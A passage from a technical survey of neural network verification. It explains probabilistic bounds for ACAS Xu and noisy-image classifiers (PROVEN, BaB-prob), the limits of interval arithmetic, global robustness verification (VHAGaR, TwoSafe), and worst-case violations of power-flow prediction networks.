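
The results for $\phi_2$ fit this fairly well. Increasing the running time from one minute to one hour should shrink the gap by a factor of $60^{1/4} \approx 2.8$. The gap shrank by a factor of 2.7 for $N_{4,3}$ and 2.6 for $N_{5,8}$, but by a factor of 7.4 for $N_{4,9}$. This last network violates the property on only 0.15% of the region, and after one minute most of its undecided boxes were probably away from the border but still too large for CROWN to decide.

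Halving the error with random sampling takes four times as many samples, regardless of the number of inputs. By this measure, boxes are more efficient for one or two inputs, the two methods are equally efficient for three, and sampling is more efficient for four or more. This explains why the two-input problems took seconds and why a million samples compare so well with an hour of proofs on $\phi_2$.

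Li and colleagues also tested a nine-input network that controls a rocket landing. With nine inputs, halving the gap takes, in theory, 256 times as many boxes. On four problems, their program stopped with gaps of 8, 23, 26 and 65 percentage points, under a looser stopping rule than for ACAS Xu. ProbStar's gaps were between 36 and 83 points. Li and colleagues did not run plain branch and bound because they expected the number of boxes to grow too fast. For images, cutting up the input space is impractical, so Wang and Tsiotras split on neurons instead.

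### Why no method can always be fast

Better splitting rules can help, but there is a limit to what any algorithm can achieve on all networks. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting violations on a grid is #P-complete, and a small construction shows why it is hard.

Take a logical formula with many variables, each of which is true (1) or false (0), made up of conditions such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$". An assignment fails this condition only if $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$. One neuron can detect that:

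$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - a - (1 - b) - c\big).$$

The neuron outputs 1 if its condition fails and 0 if it holds. Suppose a network has one such neuron per condition, and let $g$ be $\tfrac12$ minus the sum of their outputs. Then $g$ is positive exactly when all the conditions hold, so the number of 0-1 inputs with $g > 0$ is the number of solutions of the formula. Any program that can count these inputs quickly can therefore also count the solutions of any such formula quickly, which hardly any computer scientist believes is possible.

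The construction needs only one hidden layer, so the hardness result holds even for shallow networks. But it applies to the worst case. Trained networks are not built to encode logic problems, and Boetius and colleagues rightly add that the theorem does not show which problems can be solved in practice.

### What a single interval pass cannot certify

The standard remedy for loose interval bounds is to train networks for which the bounds are tight. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that this cannot completely solve the problem, even for three points on a line.

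The points are $-2$, $0$ and $2$, and a network $f$ should be negative at the outer two and positive at the middle one. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the best possible classifier is robust around each point up to any radius below 1. The toy network $f(x) = 1 - y = 1 - |x|$ achieves this, because it is positive between $-1$ and $1$ and negative outside. But on the box $[-r, r]$, interval arithmetic gives $y \in [0, 2r]$ and $f \in [1 - 2r, 1]$, so it can prove robustness around 0 only for $r < \tfrac12$, half of the true radius.

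Other networks may do better, but Mirman and colleagues show that no ReLU network allows interval arithmetic to prove robustness for all radii below 1 around all three points. A network that is robust for all these radii is continuous and changes sign at $-1$ and $1$, so it must be 0 at both. In their main theorem, they prove that if a network takes the same value at two different inputs, the interval bounds on some smaller box strictly between them include that value. Here, the value is 0, so interval arithmetic cannot show that the network is positive on the smaller box, although it is.

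They prove a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. If points are spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, interval arithmetic can prove robustness with radius $\alpha$ around every point only if there are fewer than $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ points. The limit is eight points for a radius of $\tfrac12$ and 24 for a radius of 0.1. A network with one hidden layer can be robust around any number of such points, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it above this limit.

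Both theorems assume that interval arithmetic processes each box in one pass. If we cut $[-r, r]$ at 0, the interval bounds for the toy network become exact and the proof succeeds for every radius below 1. So the theorems do not conflict with the convergence of branch and bound. But they imply that no training method can make cutting unnecessary in general with interval bounds, and cutting is the slow step when there are many inputs.

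### The uniform distribution and real encounters

The 1.43% violation rate for $N_{4,3}$ is a share of the region's volume, not the share of encounters that go wrong. The region is unusual because an aircraft at 1,256 km/h is flying faster than sound, and hardly anything except a helicopter or a balloon flies at 66 km/h or less. It makes up about one part in 5,000 of the networks' input space by volume, and its share of real encounters may be far smaller.

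Real encounters are also not uniformly distributed within the region. Aircraft follow routes and prefer certain speeds, so some combinations of direction and heading are common and others almost never occur. The system also influences its own inputs, because each turn it advises changes the distance and direction that the next network receives. A realistic input distribution would have to come from flights recorded or simulated with the system running.

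The proofs remain useful if someone obtains such a distribution. Whether CROWN settles a box does not depend on the distribution, which determines only how much probability the box carries. With a stored list of settled boxes, one can therefore compute new bounds without running the verifier again. (The program of Boetius and colleagues keeps only the running totals, so it would have to save the boxes as well.)

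Suppose that the input of the toy network instead has the density $1 - |x|$, so that values near 0 are the most common. The true probability of $y \le 0.6$ is then 0.84. The boxes of width 1/16 from the uniform case left only two undecided, those where $|x|$ is between 0.5625 and 0.625. Under the new density, the boxes proven to satisfy $y \le 0.6$ have a total probability of 0.809, and including the two undecided boxes raises the total to 0.859, so the true probability lies between these two values. If this range is too wide, the algorithm can continue from the undecided boxes.

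We can bound the violation probability without knowing the real distribution if we assume a limit on how concentrated it is. If its density is nowhere more than $c$ times the uniform density on the region, the violation probability is at most $c$ times the uniform one. For $N_{4,9}$, which has a proved upper bound of 0.29% under the uniform distribution, $c = 10$ gives at most 2.9%. Without such a limit, real encounters could all fall within the 0.15% of the region where the network violates the property, so the bound on the volume would not limit the real violation probability.

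## Noisy images: splitting on neurons instead of inputs

A camera sensor adds a small random error to every pixel. Suppose a network labels the image $x_0$ correctly but receives $X = x_0 + W$, where $W$ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. We want the probability that the correct label still scores higher than a rival label, $\Pr[g(X) > 0]$, where $g$ is the correct label's score minus the rival's. As with the aircraft networks, we know the input distribution exactly, but $X$ now has 784 coordinates for a handwritten digit and 3,072 for a small colour photograph.

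Cutting the input space into boxes fails here mainly because of the number of pixels rather than the complexity of the network. It fails even for a network without ReLUs. Let $g$ be a sum of 784 pixels with equal weights. Halving the range of one pixel shortens the range of $g$ by only one part in 1,568, so each cut achieves almost nothing. Yet a single formula gives the exact probability, because a weighted sum of Gaussian variables is Gaussian.

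### One linear bound

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, applied that formula to real networks. CROWN already computes a linear lower bound, $g(x) \ge a^\top x + b$, that holds throughout a region around $x_0$. Wherever $a^\top x + b$ is positive, $g(x)$ is positive too. The set of such inputs is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, so

$$\Pr[g(X) > 0] \;\ge\; \Pr[a^\top X + b > 0] \;=\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{a^\top x_0 + b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}}\right).$$

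CROWN's linear upper bound gives an upper bound on the probability in the same way. These probability bounds take almost no extra computation, because the ordinary worst-case analysis already produces $a$ and $b$.

In principle, the gain over the worst case could be large. Suppose the noise on each pixel is independent, symmetric and at most $r$ in magnitude. A certificate for every possible alteration requires $a^\top x_0 + b$ to exceed $r\|a\|_1$, where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. For 784 equal weights, this threshold is 28 times $r\|a\|_2$, where $\|a\|_2$ is the Euclidean length. By Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of $4.3\,r\|a\|_2$ is enough for the noisy value to stay positive with probability at least 99.99%.

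Weng and colleagues report much smaller gains. For an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, accepting a 99.99% probability instead of certainty raised the average certified radius by 76%, from 0.032 to 0.056. With four layers, the gain was 34%, and for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network it was 11%.

The looseness of the linear bound explains this. At the unaltered image, $a^\top x_0 + b$ lies below the true margin $g(x_0)$, and it falls further as the radius grows, because the lines have to enclose each ReLU over a wider range. Once it reaches zero, PROVEN can't prove anything, even though the network labels the image correctly. For the four-layer MNIST network, the largest certified radius was 0.01288 for a probability of 99.99% and 0.01295 for a probability of 5%. The true probability surely doesn't fall that much when the radius grows by half a percent.

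Gaussian noise adds a complication, since it has no upper limit and CROWN's bounds hold only within the chosen region. Weng and colleagues limit the standard deviation of each pixel to a third of the radius, so that 99.7% of the noise lies inside. This is correct for one pixel. With 784 independent pixels at that limit, only $0.9973^{784}$, or about 12%, of the noisy images stay inside in every pixel, and the formula proves nothing about the rest. (The radii above are for bounded noise, which avoids this problem.)

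In the toy network, $x$ is uniform on $[-1, 1]$ and the property is $y \le 0.6$. With one pair of linear bounds, CROWN encloses $y$ between 0 and 1, so $g = 0.6 - y$ lies between $-0.4$ and $0.6$, and we learn only that the property holds with probability between 0 and 1.

### Ellipsoids and semidefinite programs

In *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) start from an ellipsoid that contains the input with probability $p$. If the network satisfies the property on the whole ellipsoid, the property holds with probability at least $p$. To check this, they describe each ReLU by the conditions $y \ge 0$, $y \ge z$ and $y^2 = yz$, add conditions that link pairs of neurons, and combine everything in a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix of unknowns must have no negative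 eigenvalues. The method needs only the input's mean and covariance, from which Chebyshev's inequality gives a valid ellipsoid.

However, ellipsoids are overly conservative in high dimensions. With 784 independent Gaussian pixels, a ball that contains 95% of the noise has a radius of about 29 standard deviations, and the label must stay the same throughout the ball. For a linear classifier, the half-space formula gives the same 95% with a margin of only 1.6 standard deviations.

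The method also needs a lot of computation and memory. Fazlyab and colleagues tested networks with two inputs and a single hidden layer of at most 50 neurons. A layer of 1,024 neurons has about 524,000 pairs of neurons to link. When Wang and Tsiotras tried the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, their computer's 64 gigabytes of memory ran out on every problem.

### Splitting on the sign of a neuron

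BaB-prob, which Wang and Tsiotras released in September 2025, keeps PROVEN's linear bounds but applies them to parts of the problem. It defines each part by the signs of some preactivations instead of by ranges of pixels. To decide whether $\Pr[g(X) > 0] \ge \eta$, it starts with one branch that has no conditions and proceeds as follows:

1. Add up the lower bounds on the probabilities of all branches, and do the same for the upper bounds. If the lower total is at least $\eta$, the statement is true. If the upper total is below $\eta$, it is false.
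2. Otherwise, take the branch with the largest gap between its two bounds and choose an unstable neuron in it, with preactivation $z$.
3. Replace the branch with two new ones, which add the conditions $z \ge 0$ and $z < 0$. The neuron's ReLU is now exactly $z$ in one branch and exactly 0 in the other.
4. Recompute the linear bounds in both branches, bound their probabilities, and return to step 1.

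The probability of a branch is the probability that its sign conditions hold and $g(X)$ is positive. Write $\underline g$ and $\overline g$ for the linear lower and upper bounds on $g$, and likewise for the preactivations. For a branch with the conditions $z_1 \ge 0$ and $z_2 < 0$, BaB-prob uses

$$p_\ell = \Pr\left[\,\underline g(X) > 0,\; \underline z_1(X) \ge 0,\; \overline z_2(X) < 0\,\right],$$
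$$p_u = \Pr\left[\,\overline g(X) > 0,\; \overline z_1(X) \ge 0,\; \underline z_2(X) < 0\,\right].$$

The lower bound includes only inputs for which even the least favourable line meets each condition, while the upper bound includes every input that the lines cannot rule out. In the first layer, a preactivation is a weighted sum of pixels, so its two lines coincide. Bounds in later layers are valid only where the conditions on earlier layers hold, so the proof of soundness goes layer by layer.

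On the toy network, the first split gives the branches $x \ge 0$ and $x < 0$. In the branch $x \ge 0$, the first neuron outputs $x$. The second still has the lines $-x$ and $(1-x)/2$, because BaB-prob keeps the original input range $[-1, 1]$ when it recomputes the bounds. The output therefore lies between 0 and $(1+x)/2$. The upper line is below 0.6 only for $x < 0.2$, so this branch contributes between 0.1 and 0.5. The whole run looks like this:

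| Signs fixed | Branches | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First neuron | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both neurons for $x \ge 0$, first neuron for $x < 0$ | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both neurons | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

After three splits on neurons, the lower and upper bounds are both exactly 0.6. Splitting the input into boxes never makes the bounds meet, because some box always contains the border at $0.6$, no matter how small the boxes are. Once the signs of both neurons are fixed, the border is one more linear inequality and needs no approximation.

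The same reasoning proves that BaB-prob is complete, because every branch eventually runs out of unstable neurons, which makes its lower and upper bounds equal. The algorithm therefore finishes even when the true probability is exactly $\eta$, where box splitting could run forever. This guarantee holds only for piecewise linear activation functions. As *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) explains, splitting on neurons can tighten the bounds for smooth functions such as tanh but cannot make them exact, while input splitting works with any activation function.

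### The search tree of the mixed-integer program

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* points out that choosing the sign of a preactivation is the same as fixing the neuron's binary variable in the mixed-integer encoding. BaB-prob therefore explores the same kind of tree as a mixed-integer solver, but attaches a probability to each branch. For the toy network, the four final branches correspond to the four values of the binary variables $(a, b)$. The values $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each contribute 0.3. The other two cannot occur except possibly at $x = 0$, which has zero probability.

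The two searches need different kinds of bounds. A linear program returns one number, the worst value of $g$ in the branch. Computing a probability requires a bound that varies with the input, which CROWN's linear functions provide.

### Choosing the neuron

In the worst case, a network with $N$ unstable neurons still has $2^N$ final branches, so the order of the splits matters. Deep neurons are risky choices because their signs may be hard to determine. Suppose the toy network had a third neuron with preactivation $z = y - 0.6$. Its sign would settle the property, but splitting on it first gains nothing. Before any other split, we know only that $z$ lies between $-0.6$ and $0.4$, so the bounds on the probability of $z < 0$ are still 0 and 1.

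Wang and Tsiotras measure this risk by the uncertainty level of a neuron,

$$q(z) = \Pr\left[\,\underline z(X) < 0 \le \overline z(X)\,\right],$$

the probability that the linear bounds leave the neuron's sign open. It is 1 for the third neuron at the start and falls to 0 after both of the earlier neurons have fixed signs. First-layer neurons always have an uncertainty level of 0.

One version of BaB-prob splits neurons layer by layer, moving to the next layer only when the current one has no unstable neurons left, so the uncertainty level is always 0. The other version ranks neurons by a score from Bunel and colleagues, which estimates how much a split would raise the lower bound on $g$, and splits the highest-ranked neuron whose uncertainty level is at most 0.01. This version matters for convolutional networks, where a single layer can contain tens of thousands of neurons and working through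 it takes too long. On these networks, it needed up to a hundred times fewer splits. Research on ordinary verification also studies the order of splitting, and *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose it.

### Results on image networks

Wang and Tsiotras compared both versions with PROVEN and with the box-splitting algorithm of Boetius and colleagues. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, picked 30 correctly labelled training images for each, and asked whether the correct label beats a rival with at least 95% probability. Each problem had a 120-second limit on a fast graphics card. The table gives the share of problems each method decided, whether yes or no.

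| Network | PROVEN | Boxes | BaB-prob, in order | BaB-prob, by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 70% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 256 | 17% | 17% | 97% | 63% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 2 layers, 64 channels | 37% | 0% | 47% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 | 50% | 43% | 100% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4 layers, 32 channels | 3% | 0% | 13% | 33% |

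The running times show how badly boxes suit images. On the first network, box splitting took 80.02 seconds on average, of which 80.00 came from the two thirds of problems that timed out after two minutes. The same calculation for the other MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks shows that whenever box splitting succeeded, it took less than a second. The first few bounds were enough to settle those problems, and further splitting did not help with the rest.

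BaB-prob also did better than both alternatives on networks with random weights, which Wang and Tsiotras used to test different widths and depths. Splitting in order scaled better on fully connected networks, while splitting by score scaled better on convolutional ones, as in the table.

They also adapted problems from the 2025 verification competition by choosing one input region and one output condition per problem and placing Gaussian noise over the region. The number of inputs largely determines which method wins:

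| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | Boxes | BaB-prob, in order | BaB-prob, by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% | 82% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| safenlp | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99% | 100% |
| relusplitter, MNIST | 784 | 19% | 19% | 100% | 96% |
| relusplitter, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 77% | 47% | 80% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 52% | 57% |

Splitting the inputs into boxes remains the better choice for the aircraft networks, which have five inputs but 300 neurons. On the CIFAR-100 networks, which sort photographs into 100 classes, BaB-prob averaged about a minute per problem and decided only eight percentage points more of the problems than PROVEN, which took 0.17 seconds. Wang and Tsiotras left out the larger networks in this benchmark because they did not fit in the graphics card's memory.

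The image problems are easier than they sound, partly because the property involves only one randomly chosen rival label. If the correct label beats each of nine rivals with a probability of 95%, the nine failure probabilities could add up to 45%, so the probability that it beats all nine is only guaranteed to be at least 55%. Extra layers at the end of the network could cover all nine rivals at once, but they would add neurons to split.

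The noise is also tiny. Wang and Tsiotras specify it by the radius of a ball that contains 99.7% of it, and for MNIST that radius is 0.02. If the ball is Euclidean, the standard deviation is about 0.0007 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. If the radius instead limits the largest change to any pixel, the standard deviation is about 0.004. The usual 256 grey levels are also about 0.004 apart, so the noise is comparable to the error from rounding pixel values, or smaller.

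### Computing the probability of a branch

For a single inequality, the probability under a Gaussian distribution follows from $\Phi$. A branch with $k$ fixed signs has $k + 1$ inequalities that must all hold, and the probability that several inequalities hold together generally has no closed formula. *Integrals over Gaussians under Linear Domain Constraints* (Gessner, Kanjilal and Hennig, 2019) reviews the numerical methods. The default method, which Alan Genz published in 1992, transforms the region into a cube and estimates the integral from quasi-random points. It is feasible for at most a few tens of variables.

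The inequalities depend on $X$ only through $k + 1$ weighted sums, which are jointly Gaussian, so the integral has $k + 1$ dimensions regardless of the number of pixels. But every split adds a dimension, and a hard problem may need long chains of splits.

Wang and Tsiotras avoid the integral by estimating each branch probability from 100,000 random draws. They then calculate their confidence in the total using Bernstein's inequality, which is similar to Hoeffding's but takes the variance into account. The confidence exceeded 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems that BaB-prob decided. The proof of soundness assumes exact probabilities, so the method is only probably sound when they are estimated by sampling.

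Even the stated confidence is slightly too high, because the calculation uses estimated variances in place of the true ones and treats the list of branches as fixed. BaB-prob actually uses the estimates to choose which branches to split and when to stop. It could correct for this by dividing its error probability among the times it checks the estimates, as PROVERO does. Cutting off the noise at the 99.7% ball matters less, since a certified 95% for the truncated noise still implies at least 94.7% for the full Gaussian.

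If the guarantee is only going to be statistical, sampling noisy images directly is a much simpler way to get one. By the zero-failure rule, if the label survives on all 180 noisy copies of an image, we can be 99.99% confident that it survives with a probability of at least 95%. More copies are needed when the true probability is closer to the threshold, but 100,000 are enough to distinguish about 95.3% from 95%. BaB-prob uses that many samples for one bound on one branch. Since each branch has its own sampling error, a total over many small branches has to exceed the threshold by about 1.3 percentage points to reach the same confidence. Wang and Tsiotras also used direct sampling to check their method. On 60 small random networks, they took the results of *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for verification by sampling, as the truth, and both versions of BaB-prob agreed with it every time.

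Better integration methods would help with rare failures, which 100,000 draws can easily miss. Gessner and colleagues first move all the inequalities outwards until half of the random draws satisfy them. They then draw new points inside this larger region, move the inequalities back in until half of these points remain, and repeat until they reach the original region. Multiplying the fractions gives the probability. Since each fraction is about one half, a one-in-a-million event takes about 20 rounds. In *Estimating orthant probabilities of high dimensional Gaussian vectors*, Azzimonti and Ginsbourger (2016) compute a low-dimensional part of the integral by ordinary numerical integration and sample only the remainder. Both methods are more efficient than plain sampling, but their results are still estimates.

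A strict guarantee seems possible when branches have few fixed signs. One fixed sign gives two inequalities, and interval arithmetic can enclose the resulting two-dimensional Gaussian integral as tightly as needed. But a branch with ten fixed signs would require cutting an eleven-dimensional space into boxes, which brings back the problem that splitting on neurons avoids.

### A cloud around one image

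Even an exact integral would describe only noisy copies of one image. The closest two images in the MNIST test set differ by 0.33 in at least one pixel. That is more than 75 standard deviations of the noise in these experiments, even on the larger reading of the noise level, so in practice the noise never turns one person's seven into another's.

Averaging the certified probabilities of 10,000 images gives a valid guarantee for a distribution that picks one of these images at random and adds noise, but a new digit has practically no chance of coming from this distribution either. As with the certified test set, any conclusion about new digits is statistical, and 30 images are far too few. Even if noise left the label unchanged with the required probability for all 30, up to 9.5% of new images could still fail this requirement, at 95% confidence. The 30 images would also have to be absent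 from the network's training data.

Widening the Gaussian until it covers all handwritten digits would not help either. Nearly every neuron would become unstable, so the number of branches would grow very quickly, and most of the probability would fall on images that look like static. A realistic distribution over whole images has to come from something else, such as a second network that generates them.

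## Image classifiers and power grids: mixed-integer programs over every possible input

A guarantee about new inputs does not have to start from an input distribution. For MNIST, the solver looked for the worst input in a small box around a test image, but the same program also accepts a much larger region, up to the whole set $D$ of inputs the network could receive. Let $v(x)$ measure how badly the network breaks a property at $x$, and let $v^*$ be the largest value of $v$ on $D$. Then

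$$\Pr_{X \sim P}\left[\,v(X) > v^*\,\right] = 0 \quad \text{for every distribution } P \text{ on } D.$$

The result requires no samples or choice of $P$, and it still holds under distribution shift as long as the inputs stay in $D$. However, a single input determines $v^*$, even if that input is very improbable.

### Robust above a confidence threshold

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) states the literal definition of global robustness, which requires any two inputs at most $\varepsilon$ apart to get the same label. No useful classifier satisfies it, because inputs on opposite sides of a border between two classes can be arbitrarily close.

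Izza and Marques-Silva give the example of a classifier with a single input, trained on five points. It labels all five correctly and switches class at about 0.695, so the training point at 0.7 is less than 0.006 from the border between classes. They conclude that the existing definitions of robustness are problematic and that efforts to certify robustness are futile. However, such borders rule out only the literal definition, and a weaker one can still hold.

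Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, like Blohm and colleagues, require robustness only where the network is confident. They define the confidence $C_c(x)$ in class $c$ as the score of $c$ minus the highest other score. For a given kind of change, such as shifting every pixel by up to 0.05, a network is $\delta$-globally robust for class $c$ if

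$$C_c(x) \ge \delta \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{the network assigns class } c \text{ to every changed version of } x$$

for all possible inputs $x$. The smallest such $\delta$ is the minimal globally robust bound. Anyone who knows it can certify a new image by running the network once and comparing its confidence with the bound.

We can turn the toy network $y = |x|$ into a classifier by giving the class "small" a constant score of 0.6 and the class "large" the score $y$. Suppose $x$ may change by up to 0.1. Inputs with $|x|$ between 0.5 and 0.7 can cross the border at 0.6, and their confidence is at most 0.1. Every input with a confidence above 0.1 is robust, so the bound is 0.1 for both classes.

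### Two copies of the network

The definition cannot go directly into a mixed-integer program, because its constraint would have to hold for infinitely many inputs at once. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's program, VHAGaR, therefore searches for the most confident input that a permitted change can push out of its class:

$$\max_{x,\,x'} \; C_c(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x' \text{ is a permitted change of } x, \quad C_c(x') \le 0.$$

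Every input with a higher confidence than this maximum is robust. The maximum and the minimal globally robust bound differ only by the computer's numerical precision.

The program contains the network twice, once for $x$ and once for $x'$, with the usual four inequalities for each ReLU. Further constraints link the two inputs. For a shift of up to 0.05 per pixel, they are $-0.05 \le x'_i - x_i \le 0.05$ for every pixel $i$. For a black square, they set $x'_i = 0$ inside the square and $x'_i = x_i$ everywhere else. The toy classifier needs four binary variables, two for each copy, and the solver would return 0.1.

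Doubling the number of binary variables squares the number of on-off combinations. The bounds on the neurons are also loose because the input region is the entire pixel space, so few neurons are stable. VHAGaR addresses these problems in three ways.

The user can stop the search at any time. The solver, Gurobi, keeps a lower bound from the best input it has found so far and an upper bound from its relaxations, and the true maximum always lies between them.

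VHAGaR also uses the similarity of the two copies. If the change blackens one pixel, every first-layer neuron that does not receive this pixel has the same value in both copies, so the copies can share its binary variable. If a neuron receives the pixel with a positive weight, its value can only fall. VHAGaR passes these equalities and inequalities from layer to layer. Where they don't determine which of two corresponding neurons is larger, it solves small optimisation problems to find out.

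Finally, VHAGaR uses an attack to find a good starting solution. An ordinary attack looks for a harmful change to one image. VHAGaR's attack takes up to 10,000 images with a wide range of confidences and adjusts both the images and the changes by gradient steps, looking for vulnerable images that are classified with as much confidence as possible. The highest confidence it finds is a lower bound for the solver, which can then skip all cases with a lower confidence. The attack also indicates which neurons are likely to be on. A poor attack slows the solver down but cannot make the result wrong.

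Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen found that VHAGaR was 78.6 times faster on average than the same program without the shared constraints and the attack, but the speedup varied widely across the six experiments. For a small black square and a small altered patch, VHAGaR was at least 200 times faster, taking less than a minute while the plain program reached the three-hour limit. For changes of brightness and a shift of the image, it was two to five times faster. Removing the attack alone made VHAGaR 1.7 times slower, so most of the benefit came from the shared constraints.

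### How high the bounds are

The experiments covered networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothes. They ran on a server with eight graphics cards, with a three-hour limit per problem. The table gives the interval for the bound as a percentage of the highest confidence that any possible input can reach. The fourth column gives the highest confidence for any image in the dataset, on the same scale.

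| Network | Change | Bound | Highest in dataset | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons | Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% | 4 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% | 180 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | Every pixel by up to 0.1 | 49–59% | 30% | 166 |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 25% | 42% | 5 |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | Black 5 × 5 square near the centre | 18–19% | 42% | 2 |
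| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | Rotation by 10 degrees | 79% | 42% | 2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 550 neurons | Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 30–59% | 46% | 178 |
| CIFAR-10, 664 neurons | Black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 15–18% | 43% | 26 |

Across all experiments, the average gap between the two ends of the interval was 1.9 percentage points. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also adapted Marabou, a well-known exact verifier, by wrapping it in a binary search over $\delta$, and its average gap was 154.7 points. Every upper bound it produced in the main comparison was above 100%, which is uninformative because confidence cannot exceed 100%. Marabou was not built for this task, so the comparison mainly shows that the task needs a specialised program.

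The fourth column matters more for the question of new inputs. For the network with 550 neurons and changes of up to 0.1, the bound is at least 49%, but no image in the dataset has a confidence above 30%, so the guarantee is true but covers none of the images. The same goes for rotations by 10 degrees. For the network with 2,077 neurons, the bounds for pixel shifts and black squares are well below the highest confidence in the dataset, so these guarantees cover at least some real digits.

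These are averages over pairs of a class and one wrong label. Protecting a class against all nine wrong labels requires the largest of its nine bounds, which is higher than the average. The bounds can differ widely. In the network with 550 neurons, a black square near the centre can turn a five into a four only if the confidence is at most 2 points, but into a zero at up to 13 points.

### Following the difference between two inputs

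The most recent work on this property replaces the mixed-integer program with bound propagation. If we run interval arithmetic on the two copies of the toy network separately, each output lies in $[0, 2]$, so we can only conclude that the outputs differ by at most 2. If we instead propagate the difference between the copies, an input change of at most 0.1 changes each neuron by at most 0.1, so $y$ changes by at most 0.2. This proves that the toy classifier is robust above a confidence of 0.2 without using binary variables, although the true bound is 0.1.

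*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) does this with zonotopes, sets defined by a centre and several directions in which a point may move by a limited amount. Its tool, TwoSafe, tracks one zonotope for each of the two inputs and a third for their difference. If the result is too loose, TwoSafe splits the range of one direction in half. Cutting the input space into boxes and checking each one separately would miss pairs of inputs on opposite sides of a cut.

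TwoSafe measures confidence by the softmax probability. Softmax rescales a network's scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. One network it was tested on recognises human activities from wearable sensors, and has 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs scaled from −1 to 1. TwoSafe took 1.4 seconds to prove this network robust to changes of up to 0.001 per input wherever the softmax probability exceeds 60%. For changes of up to 0.01, it proved robustness only where the probability exceeds 99%.

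Athavale and colleagues also propose a weaker, symmetric definition, in which a change of label counts as a violation only if the network is confident about both inputs. This suits systems that pass uncertain cases to a person. Under this definition, TwoSafe proved robustness against input changes of 0.01 for confidence above 90% and found a counterexample for a threshold of 60%.

The TwoSafe paper describes its networks as ten times larger than those in earlier work, but it compares TwoSafe only with a tool that had handled at most 15 ReLUs. VHAGaR had already handled 2,077 neurons, though it measures confidence by the top score's lead over the others instead of by softmax probability. A softmax probability above $\tau$ implies a lead of more than $\ln(\tau/(1-\tau))$ over every other score, or about 4.6 for 99%. For VHAGaR's network with 550 neurons, the solver found vulnerable inputs with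 leads of roughly 8.9 under changes of 0.05. These inputs have a softmax probability of at least 99.8%, so the network would still not be robust with a 99% threshold.

A high threshold also carries the risk that no input reaches it, which would make the guarantee empty. Athavale and colleagues found sufficiently confident inputs in all their benchmarks except ACAS Xu, so the guarantee might be empty there. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) describes a search for the lowest confidence threshold that guarantees robustness in networks made of logic gates, which predict income from census data. When the permitted changes were large, no valid input could reach that threshold, so the guarantee covered no inputs.

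### Power grids: the largest violation

Grid operators repeatedly solve the optimal power flow problem, which is to decide how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost without exceeding the limits of any generator or line. A neural network can predict the solution from the demands about a hundred times faster than a conventional solver, but its prediction may violate those limits.

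Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, calculated how badly. They used the DC version of the problem, a linear approximation, and let every demand vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. Each network had three layers of 50 ReLUs. If $\hat p_i$ is the predicted output of generator $i$, the program maximises

$$\nu = \max_i \, \max\left(\hat p_i - p_i^{\max},\; p_i^{\min} - \hat p_i,\; 0\right)$$

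over all demands in this range. In the DC approximation, the flow on each line is a linear function of generation and demand, so a similar program finds the worst overload of a line. The solver took about 1.4 minutes for both programs on a laptop, after 3.4 minutes of computing bounds for the neurons.

The table compares the result with the largest violation among the 100,000 samples that Venzke and colleagues used for training and testing. The figures are in megawatts, averaged over five networks.

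| Grid | Demands | Generators: seen | Generators: worst case | Lines: seen | Lines: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 nodes | 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 39 nodes | 21 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 nodes | 42 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 nodes | 99 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 nodes | 199 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

With three demands, the largest violations in the samples are close to the worst case. With 99, the worst case is 6.7 times the largest sampled violation for generators and 33 times for lines, and the worst generator violation is almost a quarter of the grid's total demand. The worst violation was often at the one generator that has to make up any difference between predicted supply and demand, because the errors of all the other predictions add up there. These errors partly cancel in a random sample, but the solver searches for the demands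 at which they all have the same sign.

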